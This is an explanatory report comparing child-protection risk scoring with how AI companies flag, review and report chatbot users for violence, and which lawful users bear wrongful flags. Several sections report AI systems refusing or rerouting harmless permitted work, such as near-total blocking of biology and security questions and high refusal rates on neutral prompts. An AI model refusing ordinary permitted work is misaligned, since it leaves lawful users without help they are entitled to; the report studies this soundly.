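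Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool, still work with the county, and have interests in a company that sells data consulting. The study used the county's records, but they had a stake in the result, and the study could only compare periods before and after the launch. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

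These results are consistent with the ACLU's. The ACLU measured how often the tool's rules alone would label Black and other households high-risk, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with and without the tool. A score can label Black families high-risk more often than other families and still have a smaller racial disparity than the screeners' decisions it influences.

The study's figures on needless investigations best show who bears the errors. It defines a false positive in two ways, and the table gives the false positives under each definition as a share of all reports screeners were free to dismiss.

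| Investigated, but... | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child removed within six months | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
| No allegation substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |

Both groups had fewer needless investigations after the tool was introduced, but the gap between them barely changed on the removal measure and narrowed by less than a point on the other. The overall gap in investigations seems to have narrowed mainly because screeners sent investigators to more white families whose children were later removed by courts. That may have protected those children, but it did little to even out the burden on families who should not have been investigated.

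Among the highest-risk reports, the share of investigations that led to no removal rose, as expected when investigation is the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this increase is probably justified because the county also missed fewer serious cases, and because a family might get useful help even if no child is removed. Needless investigations as measured by substantiation, however, fell at every level of risk. Harmless families with long official records are therefore the most likely to have been worse off, but only the removal measure supports this conclusion.

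### Complaints, and similar tools elsewhere

In January 2023, Pittsburgh's public radio station carried an AP report that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool, some with encouragement from US Justice Department lawyers (WESA, 2023). The AP later reported in Youth Today that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. No outcome appears to be public.

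That story described Andrew and Lauren Hackney, parents with developmental disabilities. They took their baby daughter to the hospital when she refused to eat, and more than a year later she was still in foster care. They wondered whether the tool had singled them out. As of 2019, only hotline screeners and their supervisors could see the score, so parents in the Hackneys' position could not find out. Even if the tool did single them out, it could have affected only the decision to investigate, since the people who decide on removal don't see the score.

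The county still appears to use the tool, since its web page and the July 2026 study both describe it in the present tense. Agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools in 2021, according to the ACLU, and the county's 2024 paper names Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado. Grimon and Mills ran their randomized trial in one of those Colorado counties, Larimer. The trial is part of a research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, but Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance, which limits how much anyone could shape the results afterward.

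Oregon's human services department stopped using an algorithm after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California abandoned plans for a similar tool, partly over racial equity. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who report both decisions, cite no measurements of actual harm. Dropping a score also leaves screeners to decide on their own which reports to investigate, and in Allegheny County the racial gap in investigations was wider when they worked without one. Eiermann notes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most research on how risk scores change official decisions covers a single place, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that much of the improvement in Allegheny seems to come from the rule that makes investigation the default for high scores. An agency that showed its staff only the score might not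 get the same result.

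## Whether human reviewers correct the errors

In Allegheny County, a person could always overrule the child protection risk score, and AI companies say the same of their flags. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context because software can miss what a user meant. Human review protects lawful users only if the reviewer has information the software lacks, has time to use it, and is no more biased than the software. Researchers have tested some of these conditions in child protection, but nobody is known to have tested them at an AI company.

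Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, leads reviewers to confirm wrong flags. Algorithm aversion, the habit of ignoring a machine after seeing it make mistakes, leads them to dismiss correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research and reports that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely on software too much. Most studies of this overreliance concern tasks with a knowable answer, such as reading cockpit instruments. Algorithm aversion is more common in forecasts of what people will do, the kind of judgment a police referral requires.

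### When the score was wrong

After Allegheny County launched the AFST in August 2016, a technical fault made the software misread some of the records it used, often as zero, so a family with a history of child protection cases could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high. Researchers could not ethically have created such errors, but because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score screeners saw with the score they should have seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports that screeners were free to dismiss.

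Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those who should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators, who didn't see the score, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. So the screeners had probably spotted real problems.

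Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, which produce false positives, than scores that were too low. Below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of inflated scores. In the top range, screeners investigated 57 percent of the reports labeled high-risk by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports labeled high-risk. That was still higher than the rate for reports overall, which was about 45 percent. Some of the mislabeled families presumably belonged just below the cutoff, so a visit may have been reasonable.

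Human reviewers of AI chats see only the conversations that software has flagged. They can catch the software's overestimates of danger, but not the kind of underestimate that Allegheny's screeners corrected well, because a dangerous chat that the software rates as harmless never reaches them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why screeners caught errors. Screeners could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct, and they knew how to read those records because they had learned the job before the score existed. The score came without an explanation, and the researchers are unsure whether one would have helped. An explanation might have let screeners spot the fault, or they might have trusted it and stopped checking the files.

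The study is retrospective, so it can't separate these explanations. It also counts a score as correct if it matches what the software was designed to produce. A screener who opens the file can see that the software has overlooked an earlier case. But if the design is unfair, for instance because it counts a jail stay against a parent whom no court convicted, the screener will find the same jail stay in the file.

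### What the score alone would have decided

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child the AFST labels high-risk. After they published a first version earlier that year, county staff told them that the data contained errors, such as one child appearing under several identification numbers, and sent a new file. The corrected sample covers 35,697 children reported between August 2016 and May 2018, down from 51,750.

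| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

By this count, screeners spared about 3,100 Black children and 1,100 white children an investigation that the score alone would have triggered. The racial result was almost unchanged after the correction.

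In the first analysis, the AFST score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the screeners were right for 50.4 percent and the score for 48.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the measure is fair to screeners, because it uses the outcomes the AFST was built to predict, and they had learned from interviews that screeners were not trying to predict those outcomes.

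The table alone does not establish that the screeners corrected the score. The racial gap in their decisions was nearly the same before the tool arrived, so they may have kept deciding much as they had before. A later study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which used records through 2019, found that the gap narrowed more. The hypothetical rule would also have investigated 59 percent of the Black and white children combined, while the screeners investigated 47 percent, and the county might not have had the staff to follow it. The rule's racial gap would have been larger in relative terms too, but part of the difference in percentage points comes from how many more children it would have investigated.

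The faulty scores also complicate the comparison because Stapleton and colleagues used recalculated scores, which for some reports differed from the ones screeners saw at the time. A screener who seems to have overruled the software may have been agreeing with the faulty score it showed.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The two Allegheny studies rely on records of ordinary work, so neither can show what the same screeners would have done with similar families without scores. Grimon and Mills could make that comparison because they randomly assigned which families had scores. Their trial ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

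Every weekday morning, teams of about five workers reviewed the new reports. One member looked up records while another took notes, and the team discussed each report until everyone agreed on what to do. For families in one group, the team could also look at a score from 1 to 20, and did so at least 73 percent of the time. The score summarized the family's past dealings with the agency but left out the new allegation, which the workers had heard.

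The 21 percent fall in hospital admissions for injuries, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, could be luck, because a difference that large would turn up about 7 percent of the time if the score had no effect. The evidence is a little firmer for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). For some families the score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to open it, and their children fared about as badly as those in the group without scores, which suggests that seeing the score mattered. Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on later hotline reports or on removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

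The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and did not visit high-scoring families more often when they had it, so they did not get these results by simply following it. With the score, they chose better which reports to investigate. Investigators recorded an injury for about 11 percent of the children they investigated, up from 6 percent, and the children whom the teams left alone had somewhat less serious hospital records afterward. Since the number of visits stayed the same, better choices probably meant fewer visits to families where there was nothing to find.

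The meeting notes give some idea of how this happened. Teams with a score were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that set the allegation against the family's history. Nearly all the improvement came in difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's past and left them more attention for the current allegation.

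The racial result is large but rests on very few children. Among children in the lower-scoring half, teams without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the gap closed when teams had the score. But dividing the trial's 170 Black children by score and group left as few as 23 in a subgroup, where one child changes the rate by more than four points. Across all Black children, the investigation rate was 13 points lower with the score, and that estimate is imprecise.

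The county is richer than the average American county and 92 percent white, and it investigates a smaller share of reports than most agencies. The effects could differ where workers have different habits or where more of the reported families are Black.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had chosen which children to investigate by score alone. They could not test this directly because the law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, so they ranked the children by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30 percent. For children below that cutoff whom workers had investigated, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. For children above it whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

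Even with these generous assumptions, the score alone did no better than workers who had the score, and the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them. However, the score seems to have made workers less likely to investigate Black children with low scores. Human judgment reduced some disparities and produced another, so adding a person does not always make a system fairer. Research on bail in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in jailing.

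### The people who read flagged chats

Much less is known about AI companies' reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a small team" that reads the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of messages to get through and "cannot keep up".

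Neither account gives the number of reviewers, how many chats each one reads or how long they spend on a chat. Little is known about their training either. OpenAI trains reviewers on its policies and protocols, which should help them find rule errors. It has not published how well they, or the experts it consults on difficult cases, distinguish users who mean a threat from users who don't. Anthropic is not known to have published anything comparable about its reviewers.

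OpenAI's staff may also be fairly new to this kind of judgment. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when ChatGPT was encouraging some users' delusions, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Experience in detecting fraud does not necessarily help someone recognize a user who is about to hurt somebody.

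The best-documented human readers of ChatGPT conversations work on improving OpenAI's models, not on the safety team. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents to show that they read users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says there are reportedly hundreds of them. Their number doesn't show how carefully anyone reads a flagged chat, but it does suggest that OpenAI can find plenty of readers when it wants them.

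Staffing limits how long a reviewer can spend on each flagged account. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, the software flagged about 100,000 accounts a year. Two full-time reviewers could read them all if one person spent two minutes on each. At 15 minutes each, it would take about 14 people. If a team of five discussed every account for 15 minutes, as the Colorado teams did with their longer cases, the company would need about 70. A small team can therefore check every flag only if it reads quickly or the software flags few accounts.

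Many bans probably involve no human reviewer. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 across all categories, including violence. That is about 63,000 a day, far too many for anyone to have read most of the accounts closely.

Companies can reduce reviewers' workload by improving the software. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier for child abuse images would roughly double the share of images sent to reviewers that actually show abuse. OpenAI could calculate this because a trained person can usually tell from an image whether it shows abuse. It has published no such estimate for threats of violence.

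### Whether the same conditions hold at an AI company

The child protection studies suggest that several conditions helped reviewers improve on a score. Reviewers had information the software lacked and could disagree with it, and the agency could investigate only a limited number of families. In Colorado, reviewers also decided as a group. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. In the trial, larger teams may have achieved more equal results on some measures, but team size was not randomized.

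A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation can see, for example, that the earlier messages are chapters of a novel, but a classifier that has read only one message can't. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed most of the alerts from their monitoring software, so this kind of checking can remove many wrong flags.

But that advantage is shrinking, since OpenAI's software already includes reasoning models and the company has been training ChatGPT to recognize warning signs across long conversations. If software has read everything the reviewer can read, the reviewer contributes judgment but no new facts. The Colorado agency deliberately kept the score's inputs narrow, and Grimon and Mills think this may have helped, because workers knew they had information the score did not. AI companies have good reasons to give their software more context, since it should then make fewer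 mistakes, but doing so leaves the reviewer with less to add.

The facts that would reveal a mistake about a user's intent are mostly outside the chat. If a man types that he is going to kill his boss, his wife might know that he often says this, or his boss might know that he has been waiting in the parking lot. A child protection screener who is unsure can send an investigator to find out, but a company's reviewer can only send the police.

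AI companies seem to discuss hard cases as a group, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Tumbler Ridge account. It is unclear whether more than one person reviews an ordinary flag before a ban, so a novelist may lose an account without a second opinion.

Allegheny's screeners overruled about a third of the high-risk labels they saw, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. OpenAI's reviewers can also dismiss a flag, but they have reason to fear dismissing one wrongly. If a reviewer clears a user who later kills someone, the decision may end up in a lawsuit and in the newspapers, whereas hardly anyone outside the company will hear about a harmless user who was referred. Child protection workers have the same fear, since a child may die in a family they dismissed.

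The staff's view doesn't always determine the outcome. Anthropic reported some users to the San Francisco police despite its security staff's doubts, and OpenAI's management decided against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case.

**Limited capacity** may be the condition that matters most for lawful users. In Colorado, a team that sent an investigator to one more family had to leave out another. Workers who were afraid of missing something could change which families got a visit, but they could hardly raise the total. Allegheny's overall investigation rate also stayed at around 45 percent after the agency introduced the score, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency already investigating as many cases as it could.

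An AI company has no such limit on police referrals. Rijo reported about 200 referrals by OpenAI for the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. The police have to make the visits, so ten times as many referrals would cost OpenAI little. If fear of blame makes reviewers refer more doubtful cases, nothing forces them to choose among those cases, and the number of harmless people referred can rise even if the reviewers get better at judging who is dangerous. A voluntary cap would restore some of the pressure to choose, but it would be hard to defend after an attack by someone who was not referred because of it.

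The rest of the assumption is that reviewers are no more biased than the software. There appears to be no published evidence on this for any AI company. The child protection results offer little guidance because screeners' decisions were less uneven than the score's in Allegheny but more uneven, for a small number of Black children, in Colorado.

Human reviewers of chatbot flags also have little chance to learn from experience. About one in five investigations in Allegheny led the agency to open a case, so screeners regularly dealt with families who turned out to need help. In the invented chatbot example, about one flagged user in 1,100 was planning an attack. A reviewer who read 30 accounts a day would see about six planners a year and usually not learn which ones they were. That reviewer might start dismissing every flag, which protects lawful users but misses planners, or, to be safe,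 might refer anyone who sounds angry, which catches more planners but harms lawful users.

A company could test its reviewers' consistency by giving the same flagged chats to two of them separately and counting how often they disagree. Agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, but frequent disagreement would mean that the outcome for a user often depended on who reviewed the chat. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published such a test.

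## Which lawful AI users are likely to be flagged

No AI company is known to have broken down its wrong flags by race, language, disability or occupation. Child protection suggests where to look, because researchers know several reasons its errors fall more heavily on some families. Poor families are in contact with more mandated reporters. A record of disability or of past use of public services can count as a sign of danger. Parents who talk openly about a relapse or a violent partner reveal what investigators look for. An investigation also leaves a record that makes another one more likely.

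Each of these may have a counterpart in AI flagging, but the evidence for the counterparts varies in quality:

- Measured: someone has tested or counted the effect in a product that people use.
- Inferred: researchers have measured the effect in similar software, or it follows from a company's published rules.
- Plausible: there is a reason to expect the effect, but nobody has measured it.

Nobody has measured what share of the false flags for violence falls on any group of users. Existing measurements cover requests about biology and computer security that companies block or send to a weaker model.

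### Who is watched more closely

A family on public assistance meets more people who must report suspected child abuse or neglect, such as teachers, clinic nurses and caseworkers, than a richer family does. Chatbot software can easily check every message, so a poor user and a rich user who type the same words into the same kind of account should get the same first check. This makes the comparison with child protection much weaker on exposure to scrutiny than on other points. But users still differ in what kind of account they have, how much they write, and whether anyone reports them.

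Companies monitor some business accounts less closely than personal ones. OpenAI does not keep the prompts or answers of eligible customers who build on its models, and its staff cannot review them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its safety checks on these accounts have looked at each interaction separately. OpenAI is testing a system that would look for misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

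Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept businesses' conversations with its strongest models for at least 30 days, because some misuse is only visible across many requests. It has let some organizations keep zero retention for now, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, classifiers and enforcement apply to all traffic either way. Anthropic planned to phase in a longer-term arrangement from fall 2026 that would send flags to the customer's own staff. Many customers wanted this because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

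| Account | What the AI company keeps | Who can check a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Claude subscription | Conversations | Anthropic's staff |
| Business using Anthropic's strongest models, by default | Conversations, for at least 30 days | Automated systems by default |
| Business with Anthropic's new arrangement | The customer can store the data itself | The customer's staff |
| Business with zero retention at OpenAI | Nothing after processing the request | Nobody at OpenAI |

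Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's violent letters into Claude. At a large firm with the new arrangement, the person who checks the flag might be a colleague who can look up the case. If the lawyer works alone and pays for a personal subscription, it would be a stranger at Anthropic. (The signals Anthropic lists for the new arrangement are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, so a flag for violence might not reach the firm at all.)

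Published policies set out the difference in monitoring, but the claim that it leaves students, freelancers and unemployed people with more than their share of wrong flags is an inference. The effect may be modest, because people with a monitored work account probably confide mostly in a personal one. Review by an employer is also not always better for the person flagged, since an employer can fire them.

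### People who confide the most

There is little evidence on who confides most in chatbots. Teenagers are the best-documented group. A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026), found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions and that over half did so regularly. It is plausible but not established that people who are lonely or cannot afford a therapist also confide more than others.

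Heavy use raises the chance of being flagged more than it first appears to, because companies look for patterns over time as well as at single messages. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) demonstrates the effect with census records by counting how many of each person's attributes matched a screening rule. Asian and Pacific Islander men averaged 3.68 matches and Black women averaged 1.49, a ratio of about 2.5. The men were 4 times as likely to trigger an alert if the rule required three matches, and 107 times as likely if it required seven.

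The same arithmetic applies to chatbot users. Suppose that software picks up weak warning signs, and that one harmless user sets off one a year on average while another, who writes less, sets off 0.4. If the signs occur independently, the chances are:

| Signs needed for a flag | Heavier user | Lighter user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 33% | 1.9 |
| Three | 8.0% | 0.8% | 10 |

Requiring three signs before flagging a user spares most people, including most heavy users. The remaining wrong flags fall almost entirely on the people who write the most. Raising the threshold to protect lawful users would therefore make wrong flags rarer but concentrate them more on heavy users. The size of this effect at OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how they combine signals. Neither company has published this, so the extra burden on heavy users is inferred.

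Other people can also report a user to a company. OpenAI responds to notices and reports about content that may break its rules, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. These reports are the closest equivalent to a neighbor calling the child abuse hotline, and they probably matter little for private chats, which nobody else sees. Someone who publishes AI-generated work on a divisive subject could attract spiteful reports, but there is no published evidence that such reports have led to wrongful bans.

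### Words that stand in for danger

A behavioral health record counted as a warning sign in Allegheny's risk score. A chatbot company may not have such records, but its software analyzes users' words, and some harmless words are much more common in some groups than in others.

Researchers found this problem in older software. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews that work and similar 2019 findings by Davidson and colleagues. Language models have since replaced much of that software and can take context into account, so tests from 2026 are a better guide to current systems.

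Reclaimed slurs are hard for AI systems to judge because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting between friends. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. About 59 percent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, both from OpenAI and both with definitions added to the prompt.

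The systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, and nearly all agreed with the community's judgment less often than chance. WildGuard, an open system for checking requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. It also flagged nearly every hateful use, so it seems to have reacted to the word alone. Adding a rule that allows reclaimed language improved ShieldGemma, another system, but mainly by lowering its scores for everything, including some real abuse.

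Dialect can have a similar effect without any slur. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, although the text didn't state the writer's race. Together, these results suggest that Black users are more often wrongly flagged for hateful or abusive language. The same is plausible for violent language, but none of the tests compared how often an exaggerated threat is flagged in African American English and in standard English.

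### Users who write in other languages

AI systems might wrongly flag speakers of other languages more often than English speakers, because developers have less text in those languages to train on. Sabadin and colleagues tested this with five open systems in eleven languages, using harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives the share of these statements that three language-model systems flagged, including a smaller and a larger version of Qwen3Guard.

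| Language | Qwen3Guard, smaller | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | 26% | 61% |
| Mandarin | 40% | 23% | 61% |
| Spanish | 49% | 31% | 64% |
| Polish | 44% | 31% | 64% |
| Arabic | 43% | 29% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 23% | 20% | 57% |

The false positive rates are high because the researchers chose confusing cases, and they would be far lower in ordinary conversation. The rates were similar across languages, with no advantage for English speakers, and Hindi speakers were flagged the least. The languages differed much more in how much real hate the systems missed, so the uneven burden fell on the targets of abuse rather than harmless writers. The larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless statements than the smaller one in every language, which suggests that better models reduce the problem.

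Sabadin and colleagues warn that small samples can exaggerate differences between languages. If a system wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless statements in each of ten languages, and researchers test 100 statements per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average by chance. The paper's own tests used at least 418 harmless statements per language. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems, though they tested none of its products.

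Refusals show no clear pattern either. A refusal doesn't flag the user, but it does show what a model treats as suspect. In *IndicSafe* (2026), Mistral 7B, an older open model, refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse for GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity made up 61.5 percent of those refusals. Gemini refused nothing in either language.

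The available evidence on people who write in English as a second language is about the quality of the answers they get, not how often they are flagged. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users whose profiles described weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. An awkward phrase could plausibly make a complaint look like a threat, but nobody seems to have tested this.

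### Mentions of gender, religion and disability

Software may also flag text just because it mentions a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared how often three open safety models flagged mentions of different people in English sentences from the web.

| Model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
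| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These models come from three companies or laboratories on different continents, and all show gaps in the same direction. But an older filter had already flagged every sentence, so the sentences were not a fair sample of the web. Web pages that mention women or transgender people may also include more pornography and sex advertising, which the models are supposed to flag. In a smaller set, two student annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of what the safety models flagged. But the researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a false positive rate.

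The sentences are also about these groups, not necessarily written by their members. Transgender users presumably mention being transgender more often than other users do, so it is reasonable to infer that they are wrongly flagged somewhat more often, though mostly for sexual or hateful content.

The evidence on religion and disability is thinner. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) quotes a version of the open model Llama 3 refusing to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." On disability, the same audit instead found that models were more likely to go along with attacks on disabled people. The clearest sign of over-flagging comes from the crudest system Sabadin and colleagues tried, a keyword list that reacted to the Mandarin term for disabled people. It is therefore plausible at most that disabled chatbot users are wrongly flagged more often.

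### When software judges who is dangerous

All of the tests above concern offensive language. The closest test of judgments about violence is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models to rate how urgently police should respond to 15 invented emergency calls, on a five-level scale. Each call had two versions that differed only in a detail such as a suspect's Muslim dress, sex or race. The study ran every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin.

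When a call described violence in progress, the detail moved the average rating by only 0.015 of a level. When the danger was unclear, as with a man standing near a monument or a stranger walking behind the caller, the average shift was 0.207 of a level. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from unclear calls.

Cues about race or religion did not shift the ratings in a consistent direction. In English, nine of the 11 models rated an abandoned bag in a subway station as more urgent when the man who left it looked Muslim. But Muslim dress lowered the average rating for the man at the monument, mostly because Claude and DeepSeek lowered theirs sharply. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man made seven of the 11 models rate the call as less urgent in English. Three of the five calls that varied race produced no significant effect. Guey and colleagues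 suspect that developers have trained models hard to avoid racial stereotypes, and that this training may have overcorrected here.

Research has not consistently found that language models treat minority suspects as more dangerous. The results also depend on how a test signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as a name, a dialect or an explicit statement. In 32.4 percent of comparisons for race, using a single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues. Dialect differed from the other cues most often, which matters for chatbots because users rarely state their race but regularly write in their own dialect.

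For AI companies, the difference between clear and unclear cases matters more than the direction of any one effect. OpenAI's current test for referring a user to the police can be met without a target, a weapon or a date, so many of its cases are unclear. If its software or staff behave like the models in this study, a user's apparent religion or sex would have the most influence on those cases. This is an inference, and the study gives no basis for predicting which groups would be worse off.

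### Biologists and security researchers

Some people need to write about danger for their work. The effect on them has been measured, because Anthropic has published its policy and outsiders have tested its product.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives because it judged that Fable 5 could help someone build a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of rerouted requests by about 85 percent, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for it.

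Independent testers ran into the same limits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two sets of results from around the launch. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8 percent of tasks in a broad test of useful work, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Child protection has no exact equivalent, though a county that investigates every case labeled high-risk by default does something similar.

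Anthropic tells users doing security work to expect frequent diversions, even on routine tasks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can block a request because of text the user never typed, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A programmer who asks Claude to clean up an old project may be blocked because of text in a file they have never read. Anthropic charges users for blocked requests in biology and two other categories because, it says, its false positive rates are lowest there. Cybersecurity is not one of them, so its false positive rate is presumably higher, but Anthropic gives no figures.

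OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a similar system. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how requests that look like suspicious cyber activity go to a less capable model. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute all of the account's requests. Vaughan counts dozens of complaints from developers doing legitimate work. Complaints are a poor measure of how common the errors are, since most people who get a slightly worse answer never file one.

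Most of these false positives are mild. A biologist who gets an answer from a weaker model has not been accused of anything. The company is restricting a kind of information, as it would for a novelist who asks how to build a working bomb, and may have no view of whether the biologist is dangerous. The harm grows if repeated blocks become evidence against the person. Vaughan's description suggests that at OpenAI repeated blocks can lead to limits on the whole account. Anthropic is not known to have said whether diverted requests count toward a ban.

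### Who can get verified

Both companies offer professionals who prove their identity a way around these blocks. OpenAI's scheme for security work began in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals must pass an identity check and have an eligible paid plan, extra account security and a hardware security key, a small device that confirms the owner's identity at login. Existing users had until 1 October to meet these requirements. Individuals may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. Organizations apply separately, and can seek approval for two further tiers with fewer refusals.

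Anthropic runs one verification program for defensive security work and another that gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards. It also offers scientists subsidized subscriptions, which require a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution. The subscriptions don't change the safeguards, but like the verification programs, they favor people whose employers can vouch for them.

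Identity checks exclude some people too. The version of Anthropic's rules preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* accepts a passport, driver's license or national identity card, but not a digital or temporary paper ID. A refugee with only temporary papers could not pass.

Under these rules, students, hobbyists, independent researchers and people without standard documents will probably still be blocked more often than employees of established institutions. Security is more open than biology because OpenAI lets individuals apply. Neither company is known to have published how many people applied, how many it turned down or why.

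Even users who pass verification take on a risk. A security researcher who writes exploits under a verified identity attaches a real name to the kind of writing that software is most likely to flag. This should usually help, because a reviewer can see that the researcher is a professional. But if the reviewer still wrongly judges the researcher to be dangerous, the company can report them by name.

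### Novelists, survivors and people with frightening thoughts

No comparable scheme exists for people who write about violence for other lawful reasons.

| Group | What they may write | Evidence of extra wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Novelists and students of writing | Violent scenes, attackers' thoughts | Inferred from school monitoring, where homework and a short story set off alerts |
| Journalists and historians | Questions about past attacks and methods | Plausible |
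| Survivors of violence | Descriptions of attacks, anger at the attacker | Plausible, and one test found the opposite problem |
| People with intrusive thoughts | Unwanted images of hurting someone | Plausible |
| People with psychosis | Fear of enemies, talk of self-defense | Plausible |

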